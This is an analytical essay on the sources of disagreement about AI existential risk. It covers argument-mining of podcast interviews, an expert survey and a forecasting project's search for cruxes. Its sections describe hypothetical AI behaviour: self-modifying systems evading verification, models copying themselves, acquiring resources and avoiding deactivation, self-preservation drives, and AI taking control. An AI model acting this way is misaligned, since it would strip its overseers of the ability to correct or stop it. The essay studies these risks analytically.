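- A forecast describes how things will be. LeCun says that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them.
- A causal premise connects a cause to an effect. LeCun says that these assistants will block manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk mail.
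- A definitional premise explains what a term means or what counts as an example of it. Yampolskiy says that controlling a superintelligence permanently amounts to building a perpetual safety machine.
- An evaluative premise calls something good or bad. Yampolskiy's warnings depend on the destruction of humanity being bad, which he didn't need to spell out.

The models also added unstated premises wherever the stated ones weren't enough to support the conclusion, on the assumption that each speaker meant the argument to be coherent. This is how they produced the premise about bug-free software that Yampolskiy left unstated.

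About 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one implicit premise. Speakers left out 43% of their value judgments, 40% of their definitions and 32% of their causal claims, but only 9% of their facts and 5% of their forecasts. Koçak and colleagues suggest that people leave out values and definitions because they consider them obvious. In arguments about existential risk, the values often are obvious, since almost everyone already believes that extinction would be bad.

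The 76% figure is a rough estimate. An earlier version of the study, which stopped at April 2025, put it at 96% and found that speakers left out more than 90% of their moral premises. Most of the interviews were the same, so much of the difference must come from the method. A strict enough checker will find gaps in nearly any everyday argument. Both versions show that people normally leave out premises, but not exactly how often.

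### LeCun against Yampolskiy

To compare two arguments, the models first check whether one person could hold both conclusions. If not, they look for divergences, which are incompatible claims about the same proposition, one from each argument. Some divergences depend on others. If Ruth and Omar disagree about whether anyone will build her agent, they will also disagree about whether it will be running power stations in 2040, and settling the first question in Omar's favour would settle the second. The models would label the first a root divergence and the second a derivative one.

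LeCun concluded in his interview that rogue superintelligence, AI-assisted bioweapons and mass persuasion by AI are overstated dangers that people can manage. The models found three separate routes to this conclusion. One combines his two claims about personal assistants with two more, that every technological breakthrough in history has led to countermeasures, and that AI breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. In the notation of the study, where + joins premises that work together and ⇒ means that they imply the conclusion, this becomes

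(smart assistants + assistants block attacks) + (countermeasures emerge + breakthroughs spread) ⇒ the dangers are manageable.

Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee long-term control of a superintelligence. Besides comparing such control to perpetual motion and bug-free software, he argued that AI systems will keep learning and eventually modify themselves. Such a system could store parts of its code elsewhere, and no formal check could verify it with complete certainty. He added that people can recover from cybersecurity mistakes but would get no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

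The two men agree that extinction is unacceptable and on the current state of AI. Koçak and colleagues reduce the men's disagreement to forecasts and causal questions, such as how fast AI will gain new capabilities and whether people could recover from a failure.

But whether people could recover depends on the system. LeCun's attacking AI faces defenders at least as smart as it is, while Yampolskiy's superintelligence rewrites itself and may have no equal. Yampolskiy already accepts that people recover from failures in cybersecurity, the closest thing in his argument to LeCun's spam filter, and LeCun might accept that nobody would recover from losing control of a system with no rivals. If so, they should first discuss which of these systems is coming. Their disagreement about that would remain even if they agreed on every definition.

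The earlier version of the study compared different conclusions from the same two interviews. It gave LeCun's decisive premise as "AI behavior can be controlled through design" and Yampolskiy's as "Controlling AGI or superintelligence is fundamentally impossible", and classified the conflict as factual. But the first premise is about AI and the second is about AGI or superintelligence, so someone who thought people could control chatbots but not superintelligence could accept both. LeCun and Yampolskiy probably do contradict each other, because LeCun believes that engineers can control human-level AI, but his premise as quoted doesn't specify that level of capability.

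### What is left for definitions

Koçak and colleagues did this for every pairing of an optimistic and a pessimistic conclusion about existential risk, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. They did the same for jobs and for human relationships. They then checked whether each type of premise was more common among the root divergences than in the arguments generally. For one pair of arguments,

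baseline for a type = premises of that type in both arguments ÷ all premises in both arguments.

If two arguments have ten premises between them, including four facts and one forecast, the baselines are 40% for facts and 10% for forecasts. If the arguments differ only on the forecast, forecasts make up 100% of the disagreement, against a baseline of 10%. The table gives the averages over all pairs, with baselines in brackets.

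| Type of root divergence | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.2% (28.7%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.7%) |
| Definitional | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

For existential risk, the first four types add up to 96%, and definitions make up the other 4%. The 7,477 pairs behind these figures come from only 193 conclusions, because each conclusion appears in many pairs. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly resampling the conclusions. Causes and forecasts were still clearly more common among the roots than in the arguments generally, and facts and values were less common. Definitions showed no clear difference.

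These figures are strong evidence against the claim that the dispute over existential risk is mostly verbal. If people were arguing about what "AGI" or "intelligence" means, far more of their disagreements should stem from definitions. The figures also weaken the idea that the two sides want different things. Koçak and colleagues note that the Forecasting Research Institute's months of structured discussion between opponents also pointed to disagreement about forecasts and causes more than about morals.

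The method can detect arguments about definitions and values when speakers make them openly. Eugenia Kuyda, who defends AI companions, told Fridman that 80% of conversations with them make people feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute figures like this but preferred real human contact, and all the root divergences between him and Kuyda were about values. In the debate over relationships, people often discuss what counts as genuine connection, and the share for definitions rises to 10%. But that debate has few pairs, so even this figure could not be reliably distinguished from its baseline.

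But the 4% is less reliable than it looks. In the earlier version of the study, definitions made up 17% of root divergences over existential risk, against a baseline of under 4%, which suggested that they caused far more than their share of the disagreement. Values rose from 1% in that version to 11% in the later one. The other three types hardly changed, and causes and forecasts together made up about two thirds of the roots in both versions.

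The drop may be partly due to a stricter test for disagreement. The earlier version also counted two arguments as disagreeing if their premises conflicted, and it kept 96% of the pairs. The later version required that nobody could hold both conclusions, and it kept 82%. The pairs it removed may have included some arguments that were partly about words. But the later version also covers more conclusions and allows several roots per pair, so this is only a guess.

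### Could the method miss people who mean different systems?

If Ruth and Omar had been guests on the podcast and argued as they did at work, Omar would have said that people can always stop software, and Ruth would have said that AI will prevent people from shutting it down.

If the models detect that Omar is talking about his office chatbot, they will remove the pair, because one person could hold both conclusions. If they don't, they will find a conflict over whether people can always stop AI, and probably classify it as causal. Either way, the count for definitions stays the same. Although Ruth and Omar never said what they meant by "AI", the models have no gap to fill, because each argument is coherent when "AI" has the meaning its speaker intended.

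The 4% measures how often stated or inferred definitions conflict, not how often people have different systems in mind. The pairs that the models removed give a rough idea of how common the latter is. Of 9,182 pairs of opposed arguments about existential risk, the models classified 18% as having conclusions that one person could hold together. If the people in all of those pairs were talking about different things, and 4% of the remaining disagreements were about definitions, the two groups would make up about 21% of all pairs. This estimate overcounts because two conclusions can be compatible for many reasons, and undercounts because it leaves out cases like Ruth and Omar that the models missed.

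Still, guests contradicted each other much more directly about existential risk than about the other topics. The models removed 63% of the opposed pairs about jobs and 74% of those about relationships. These figures give little support to the idea that optimists and pessimists about extinction are mostly discussing separate subjects.

In the study's catalogue, the most common optimistic argument about existential risk, made by ten speakers, is that current AI is narrow and improving gradually, with no visible path to a sudden human-level system. The most common pessimistic argument, made by twelve, is that AI will become vastly more capable than people and pursue goals that leave no place for them. The first argument is mainly about whether such a system is coming soon, and the second is mainly about what it would do, so the two sides may sometimes be talking past each other. The optimists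 conclude that catastrophe is neither imminent nor credible, but their argument supports the first claim much better than the second. Byrnes noticed the same confusion about timing in the Munk Debate.

The models were supposed to use the five types, but they gave a handful of conflicts about existential risk other labels, such as "presupposition clash". In one, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and another guest disagreed about where existential risk would come from. The researchers reclassified it as causal. They had a fixed rule for such cases and published every decision, and the cases were far too few to affect the results. But the rarity of the label is weak evidence of how often presuppositions clash, since the models had instructions not to use it.

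A capability assumption can also be a forecast, such as Ruth's belief that somebody will build her agent by 2040. Forecasts were more than twice as common among the root divergences as in the arguments generally, which supports the idea that people disagree because they expect different systems. But people don't seem to leave those expectations unstated, since speakers stated 95% of the forecasts that the models found. Values and definitions, the types they most often left out, were not over-represented among the roots. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from forecasts that both sides state but nobody compares. Causal claims are the best candidates for hidden sources of disagreement, since speakers left out about a third of them and they made up 40% of the roots.

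### How far to trust the numbers

Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments, from a sample of 30 speakers. Neither found anything that the models had made up, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. This supports the lists of premises, but the check didn't cover the comparisons between speakers, which produced the figures for root divergences. The evidence for the comparisons is mostly that the models agreed with each other. When both worker models matched a conflict over existential risk, they agreed on its type 85% of the time. That is good enough for a category as large as causal claims, but definitions are only 4%, so a fairly small number of wrong labels could change that figure a lot. Models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence.

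A reviewer can confirm that an implicit premise would make an argument work, but not that the speaker believed it. Koçak and colleagues claim only to analyse the reasoning that people express, which may differ from the reasoning that convinced them.

All the evidence also comes from one podcast. In the earlier version, academics and technology executives made up more than 60% of the guests who discussed AI risk, and about 88% of those guests were men. Fridman has hours to ask guests what they mean, so people probably leave more unsaid in a television debate or an online argument. Most of the guests never replied to each other. The models compared the chip designer Jim Keller, in episode 70, with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, in episode 475. AI had changed enormously between those interviews, so two such guests might seem to disagree only because they were talking about different years,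 which they could have quickly discovered in a conversation.

### Tool or agent

Koçak and colleagues noticed in the earlier version that arguments about existential risk kept returning to whether speakers treated AI as something people design or as something that emerges and may surprise its makers. Field found a similar split in his survey of experts, between seeing AI as a controllable tool and seeing it as an uncontrollable agent. The survey came out in February 2025, so its figures reflect what experts thought before most of the recent progress.

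The two clusters are groups of beliefs that tend to go together, not groups of people. Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many people must hold a mixture of beliefs from both clusters. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both, which is a sensible position that neither cluster describes.

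Field gave the experts the same definition of AGI, an AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, but they still disagreed about how it would be developed. Only 27% thought that existing machine learning methods could produce it. Safety researchers' average agreement with that claim was 3.6 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), compared with 2.4 for academics and 2.3 for people in industry. So a safety researcher warning about AGI was more likely to be picturing a system built with existing methods, while an academic was more likely to think that AGI needed a discovery nobody had made.

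Some of the experts saw this problem. Field asked what people most often get wrong about catastrophic risk from AI. One expert wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another complained that people assume everyone who warns of catastrophe is talking only about LLMs, a complaint that could apply to the first expert. Someone can also believe that AGI needs new methods and still worry about its risks. Of the experts, 51% expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, and only 27% thought existing methods were enough for AGI. At least 24% must therefore have held the first view without the second, a group that would include Byrnes.

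The differences Field reports between professions are based on very few people. Every average for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. It is also hard to generalise from the sample as a whole, because only 111 of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part. If about 48 of those 111 agreed that the risks are overstated, the share among everyone he invited could be anything from 4% to 94%, depending on what the others thought. The true share is unlikely to be near either end, but people with strong feelings about AI safety may have been more or less likely than others to reply.

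People who start a survey but don't finish it are a smaller problem. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on Grace and colleagues' surveys of AI researchers reports that 95% of those who began the 2023 survey reached the final question. Even if those who dropped out had all been the least worried, the median estimate of extinction risk would still have been 5%. In Field's survey, only 87 of the 111 participants (78%) got past the reading in the middle, so his results after that point are less reliable.

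In the much larger University College London survey that Responsible AI UK describes, researchers answered an open question about their worries. The question didn't mention AGI or catastrophe, so they had to choose the system and the harm themselves. Few people may think of extinction first, even if most would agree when asked that researchers should be concerned about it. The two surveys therefore don't contradict each other, but Field's 77% doesn't measure how many experts are very worried about extinction.

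### Does unfamiliarity cause low concern?

Field also asked the experts how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. He found that 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% had either never heard of it or had *only* heard of it. So at least 37% had heard of it, and probably quite a few more, though his abstract says that only 21% had.

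The experts who knew less about AI safety also tended to worry less. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI more capable than they are. Among the experts familiar with it, 15% thought that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

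He may be right, but his figures fit other explanations just as well. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so concern may lead to familiarity. The safety researchers could account for much of the pattern, since they know the ideas and worry about the risks as part of their job. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23. If the seven safety researchers rated their knowledge two points higher than everyone else did on the five-step scale, which is a guess, a rough calculation suggests that the gap between the two groups would alone produce a correlation of around −0.15, more than half of the total.

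People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. Since 51% expected a drive for self-preservation and 63% knew next to nothing about instrumental convergence, at least 14% must have reached much the same conclusion without being familiar with the term.

Field's survey also included an experiment, which is a better way to look for a cause. Each expert rated the same statements before and after reading one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote a dramatic account of the near future. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. The experts liked Russell's text best. Concern rose slightly overall, but none of the changes was large enough to rule out chance.

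The experiment may have been too small and too brief to detect an effect of learning about AI safety. About 22 people per text completed it, so the final averages of two groups would have had to differ by roughly 0.7 points on the five-point scale to stand out from chance. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading can detect smaller changes, but probably not slight ones. The reading also took less than five minutes, and a few pages by Russell aren't enough to make someone familiar with a field of research. Among these experts, those who are less familiar with AI safety tend to be less concerned, but nobody knows whether unfamiliarity is the cause. To find out, researchers would have to teach the ideas properly to a random half of a much larger group of sceptics and ask everyone again some months later.

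## What happens when opponents search for cruxes together

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people argue about AI risk for eight weeks. Most of their views barely changed, as with Field's experts, who had read about the subject for less than five minutes. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree jointly design a test or an analysis of their disagreement. Participants had to put numbers on what they expected AI to become, so the results give some idea of how much of the dispute comes from different capability assumptions.

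### Eight weeks of argument

The project followed a 2022 forecasting tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the tournament had moved neither side much. Critics suspected that participants had spent too little time on each other's arguments, so the organisers made the new project smaller and more intensive. They invited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also invited eleven concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

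The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended question sessions with outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent, where the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when the online discussion turned combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

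The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. AI that took permanent control but let people live would not count, though many surveys would call it disempowerment.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
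|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but little of this change can be credited to the sceptics. Three of the six cited how politicians and the public were responding to AI soon after the release of GPT-4, and one of these three lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%. Another participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over without wiping people out, a drop that partly reflects how the outcome was defined. There was no comparison group that followed the news without joining the debate, so it is hard to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of that spring's events.

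### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things after that, or disagreed about questions much broader than AI.

To check for misunderstanding, they asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups gave similar accounts of the sceptics' case, which was that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing every human is hard, and that the evidence is mostly theoretical. Their accounts of the case for concern were also similar, and included the arguments that nobody knows how to align AI and that competition discourages caution. To that case, the sceptics added the argument that even a small chance of disaster justifies precautions. The concerned group rarely used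 this argument and had less need of it, since most of them didn't think the chance was small.

The report calls this moderate evidence against misunderstanding in one place and strong evidence in another. Moderate seems right, because the organisers compared the summaries themselves, without an independent judge, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. People can also summarise an argument correctly while imagining a different AI system from the one it is about. For example, a sceptic who writes that alignment is hard may be thinking of a chatbot that gives bad advice.

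### How to score a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They turned the most promising into 33 questions that each person answered in about ten minutes, and four that took about an hour each. Nearly all would have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a yes and the chance of catastrophe given a yes, and the organisers worked out the chance of catastrophe given a no.

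They then scored each crux in two ways. The value of information is how much one person expects to learn from the answer. If C is a yes to the crux and U is an existential catastrophe caused by AI, then

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U)).

D measures how far a new estimate is from an old one. Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and for a yes-or-no question it is

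D(new, old) = new × log(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old)).

The report gives an example that fits Ruth. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a yes at 20%. A yes would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. With logarithms to base 10, D is 0.0536 for a yes and 0.0025 for a no, so

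value of information = 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127.

An oracle that told Ruth whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.244, so this crux is about 5% as informative as an oracle. The most informative crux in the set was about this good for the median concerned participant. For the median sceptic, it was nearly 10% as informative as an oracle, but someone who is already almost certain has much less to learn from an oracle.

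A crux scores zero if neither answer would change the person's estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, which contains the project's data and code, includes an example with a participant called Eve. She puts the chance of doom at 3% and would keep it there even if AI came to drive the most expensive cyberattacks.

The value of discrimination is how much closer the answer should bring two people:

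value of discrimination = gap now − [w × gap if C + (1 − w) × gap if not C].

For two estimates a and b, the gap is D(a, b) + D(b, a), which simplifies to (a − b) × log(odds of a ÷ odds of b). The weight w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for a yes, based on the geometric mean of their odds. A positive score means they should end up disagreeing less, and a negative score means more.

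### Why agreeing about the crux doesn't help

People with consistent beliefs can't expect to become more worried on average, because if they expected to, they should be more worried already. During the project, one sceptic saw perhaps a 50% chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, and decided that the forecast must be too low and should be ten times higher.

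The same principle limits what a crux can do for two people who agree on its probability, q. Suppose Ruth's estimate of catastrophe is a now, a₁ after a yes and a₀ after a no, and Omar's estimates are b, b₁ and b₀. The gap they should expect, in ordinary percentage points, is

q(a₁ − b₁) + (1 − q)(a₀ − b₀) = [qa₁ + (1 − q)a₀] − [qb₁ + (1 − q)b₀] = a − b,

which is the gap they have now.

For example, Ruth might have the figures above and Omar those of an imaginary sceptic in the report, who starts at 1% and would go to 3.4% after a yes and 0.4% after a no. The crux might be whether someone catches an AI seizing computers for its own use. A yes would alarm Omar, but Ruth might be relieved that governments would finally act. It would shrink the gap between them from 24 percentage points to less than 3, while a no would widen it to about 29. Because a no is four times as likely, the average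 gap they can expect is still 24 points.

Measuring the gap with logarithms doesn't change this. The logarithmic gap is a convex function of the two estimates, so its average over the possible answers is never smaller than the gap between the average estimates. If two people agree on the probability of a yes, the value of discrimination therefore can't be positive. Resolving a crux can be expected to bring two people's estimates closer only if they disagree about how likely a yes is.

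The project's best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The question was the strongest convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The report illustrates it with a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

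| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| After a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| After a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |

If Yael is right about the chance of a yes, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. If Blake is right, it falls to 20.9, because Blake thinks good news is more likely than Yael does. The compromise probability of 22% gives an expected gap of 21.7 points. The report applies the 5.35% reduction on the logarithmic scale to the ordinary gap and gets 21.48 points, which is slightly too low. By either calculation, the best crux closes only about a twentieth of the gap.

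This 5% is a poor measure of how open-minded Blake and Yael are. It is small partly because their forecasts for the crux are fairly close, and partly because neither answer would change Blake's view much.

### What people expected by 2030

If the groups disagreed only about capability, their answers would have been very different from the ones they gave. In the report's hypothetical example, Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. But Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Finding out whether it happened would remove 99% of their disagreement.

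Unlike Alice and Bob, the real participants still disagreed widely when they assumed the same capabilities. If METR found the three dangerous abilities, the median sceptic would put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, ten times the original estimate, while the median concerned participant would put it at 25%.

On two questions about ability, the sceptics expected more from AI than the concerned group did. They gave it a 70% chance of reliably writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug by 2030, compared with the concerned group's 65%, and a 20% chance of solving one of several famous problems in mathematics, compared with 10%. The groups were much further apart on what AI would do without permission. The sceptics gave METR's finding a 1% chance, while the concerned group gave it 25%. The sceptics gave a 2% chance that an AI would write better AI software and release it without anyone asking,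 and the concerned group gave 10%. In the terms used earlier, the sceptics had lower expectations for the kind of system and its freedom to act than for its ability.

The most informative cruxes also differed between the two groups. Besides METR's tests, the concerned group's included a solution to the alignment problem and a war between major powers. The sceptics would learn more from progress in weapons that could kill everyone, or from an AI intentionally swinging an election. The median person in either group would learn nothing from six of the questions, including whether American economic growth would average 4% a year and whether the government would require companies to test AI before releasing it.

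The same evidence can lead people to opposite conclusions. In answer to a question about 2070, ten participants said they would be more worried about catastrophe if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year, eight said they would be less worried, and four said neither. Both groups of participants included people who would be more worried and people who would be less worried. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would mean that dangerous AI was close.

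Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that expectations for 2030 explain little of the disagreement. They admit that someone might still find a better crux, and that they didn't ask how people would react if several surprising things happened together. The sceptics' low starting estimates also limited how much they could expect to change their minds, since someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%.

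### What people expected later

The two groups gave similar odds that AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median was 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering never.

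The sceptics expected such a long delay for several reasons. The remaining few percent of tasks might include many important ones, as has happened with self-driving cars. An AI that excels at desk work might still lack the robots it needs to take control of physical resources. People might also decide not to use it widely. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance of happening by 2100, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant. So when the groups agreed that powerful AI was coming this century, the sceptics were often picturing a tool that still depended on people, while the concerned group was picturing something closer to a successor to humans.

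The report names four main sources of long-term disagreement:

- how long it will take for AI to become far more capable than humans in all relevant domains
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would still be difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger.

The first three are largely capability assumptions, since they concern how capable an AI will be, when it will arrive and what kind of system it will be. The fourth is about people, so two participants could agree completely about the AI and still disagree about whether governments would act in time. This may be why no single test of AI came close to settling the argument.

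The organisers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, AI halving the population, and AI leaving most people with very low well-being.

| Period | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures don't add up exactly because each is a separate median. The groups end up only ten points apart, mostly because the period is longer. Before 2100, the broader definition reduces the ratio between the groups' estimates but leaves them 27 points apart, slightly more than they were on existential catastrophe. Much of the dispute is therefore about when AI will do serious harm. The timing matters because a danger in 2040 calls for different policies from a danger in 2400.

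Several sceptics also found their own risk estimates worrying. One considered even a 1% risk high, and another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. As in the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, people disagreed more about what would happen than about which outcomes would be bad.

### Disagreements wider than AI

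Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humans, after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within decades. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would go on thriving beside something smarter, since many large animals went extinct after humans arrived.

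A concerned participant, alias Teshi, noticed that the two groups also calculated the risk differently. Sceptics listed the steps needed for extinction. If there were five steps, each with a 30% chance, the chance of extinction would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. The concerned group listed the steps needed for survival. If there were five steps, each with an 80% chance, the chance of survival would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%, leaving a 67% chance of extinction. Both calculations are correct, but each list leaves out other ways of reaching the same outcome. Splitting almost any outcome into many steps can make it look unlikely, so participants needed to argue about what would happen if the steps failed.

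Sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see AI do something dangerous first. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* describes a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. A reasonable person might answer one in six when asked how confident they are that a star *will* come up, and four in six when asked whether one *could*. The participants all answered the same question about AI, but people who count only demonstrated dangers will tend to give lower answers than people who count every danger they can't rule out.

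For each group, the most informative crux that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. For sceptics, it was whether the typical superforecaster would come to put the risk at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The researchers' crux would make no difference to the median sceptic, and it was the one most likely to widen the disagreement between the groups. In the report's example, Riley, from the concerned group, would go from 30% to 15% if the researchers became less worried and to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. She thought the researchers were very unlikely to become less worried, so her disagreement with Riley would probably grow.

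This could be loyalty, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treated their allies' opinions as a sign of new evidence. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises a theorem by Robert Aumann that explains why the lack of trust matters. Two perfectly rational people can't go on disagreeing if they begin with the same beliefs and each knows the other's current estimate and that the other is rational. The participants knew each other's estimates and went on disagreeing, so at least one of the other conditions must have failed. Rosenberg and colleagues' report suggests that the groups began with different assumptions and also didn't trust each other's reasoning.

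### Problems with the questions and the sample

Unclear wording may also have contributed to the disagreement between the groups. A reader of the report asked what "avoid deactivation in the wild" meant in the METR question. An AI could do it by renting servers from several companies and starting a new copy whenever someone shut one down, or by breaking into secure computing centres, which is much harder. James, a sceptic, similarly worried that a model might only barely qualify. Blake may have been imagining the easy version and Yael the hard one. If so, their estimates for what would follow if the answer was yes differed partly because they had different systems in mind.

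Another reader, who largely agreed with the concerned group, found the focus on extinction misleading and thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than other extremely bad outcomes. The reader also wondered whether AI would count as the main force shaping the future if people followed the advice of AI systems that served them well, or gradually merged with AI. Two people could give dates centuries apart for when AI becomes the main force because only one of them counted these cases.

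Participants also struggled to predict their own reactions. The organisers asked the concerned group how likely they would think existential catastrophe was if AI caused two disasters, the second larger than the first. The median answer was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after an hour's, and individual answers in the longer exercise ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants often said new AI policies wouldn't affect their estimates much, yet several lowered them that spring because politicians were paying attention. If people can't tell in advance what would change their minds, a score based on their predictions can't identify cruxes very reliably.

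The sample was small, and the organisers had chosen people who strongly disagreed. When they tested the rankings by repeatedly drawing new groups of eleven from the same participants, most of the sceptics' ranking turned out to be noise, and only a few cruxes stood out for either group. The participants can't represent everyone who is or isn't worried about AI, and people whose estimates fell between those of the two groups might have had quite different cruxes.

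### Adversarial collaboration in other fields

Participants in adversarial collaborations usually don't change their views much. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in the behavioural sciences. About 34% said someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. None of the scholars said the results had favoured their opponent's theory over their own, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their minds enough.

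Most of the scholars found the work harder than an ordinary project, but most also thought it produced better research, and none thought it produced worse. Serious conflicts were rare, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, though nine of them only under the right conditions. They recommended choosing open-minded opponents, bringing in a neutral referee and writing down predictions before seeing any results. These verdicts are probably too favorable, because all the scholars came from projects that had finished or nearly finished, and nobody who had given up on one replied.

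Many of these collaborations ended with both sides learning when each theory held. In the AI dispute, the equivalent would be to agree on which systems the sceptics are right about and which the concerned group is. But those scholars could run an experiment and look at the results, which Blake and Yael could not do. The people arguing about AI had to wait until 2030 for most of their cruxes and until 2100 for the main question.

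More recently, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026) brought together researchers who disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. LLMs extracted each side's claims, identified the central disagreements and suggested experiments, which the researchers refined and ran. People overestimated even more when the minority in the display was also a minority in their own community. After both sides saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

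Mellers and colleagues did not compare this with a collaboration without AI, so the experiments alone may have produced the convergence, without any help from the LLMs. Tetlock worked on all three of these studies, so more evidence on the method from other researchers would be useful. For AI risk, the most useful step to copy may be sorting the claims before anyone makes a forecast. If Blake and Yael had each described the AI they thought would pass METR's test, a moderator could have split the question wherever their descriptions differed.

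## Whether events settle the disagreement

Blake and Yael would have to wait until 2030 to resolve most of their cruxes, but other predictions about AI were tested much sooner. In 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, and matched a team of professional forecasters. If people disagree about the danger because they assume different capabilities, some of those disagreements should end when the capabilities arrive.

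### Which claims events can refute

When AI gains a new ability, that counts against people who said it wouldn't, but few people in the debate rest their whole case on such a claim. Events could refute LeCun's claim that bigger LLMs won't reach human-level intelligence. They can't yet test his belief that engineers could make a planning system safe, because nobody has built one as capable as he envisions. Kapoor and Narayanan's thesis is mostly about slow adoption, so new abilities are weaker evidence against it. The AI 2027 team's dates are most vulnerable to slow progress.

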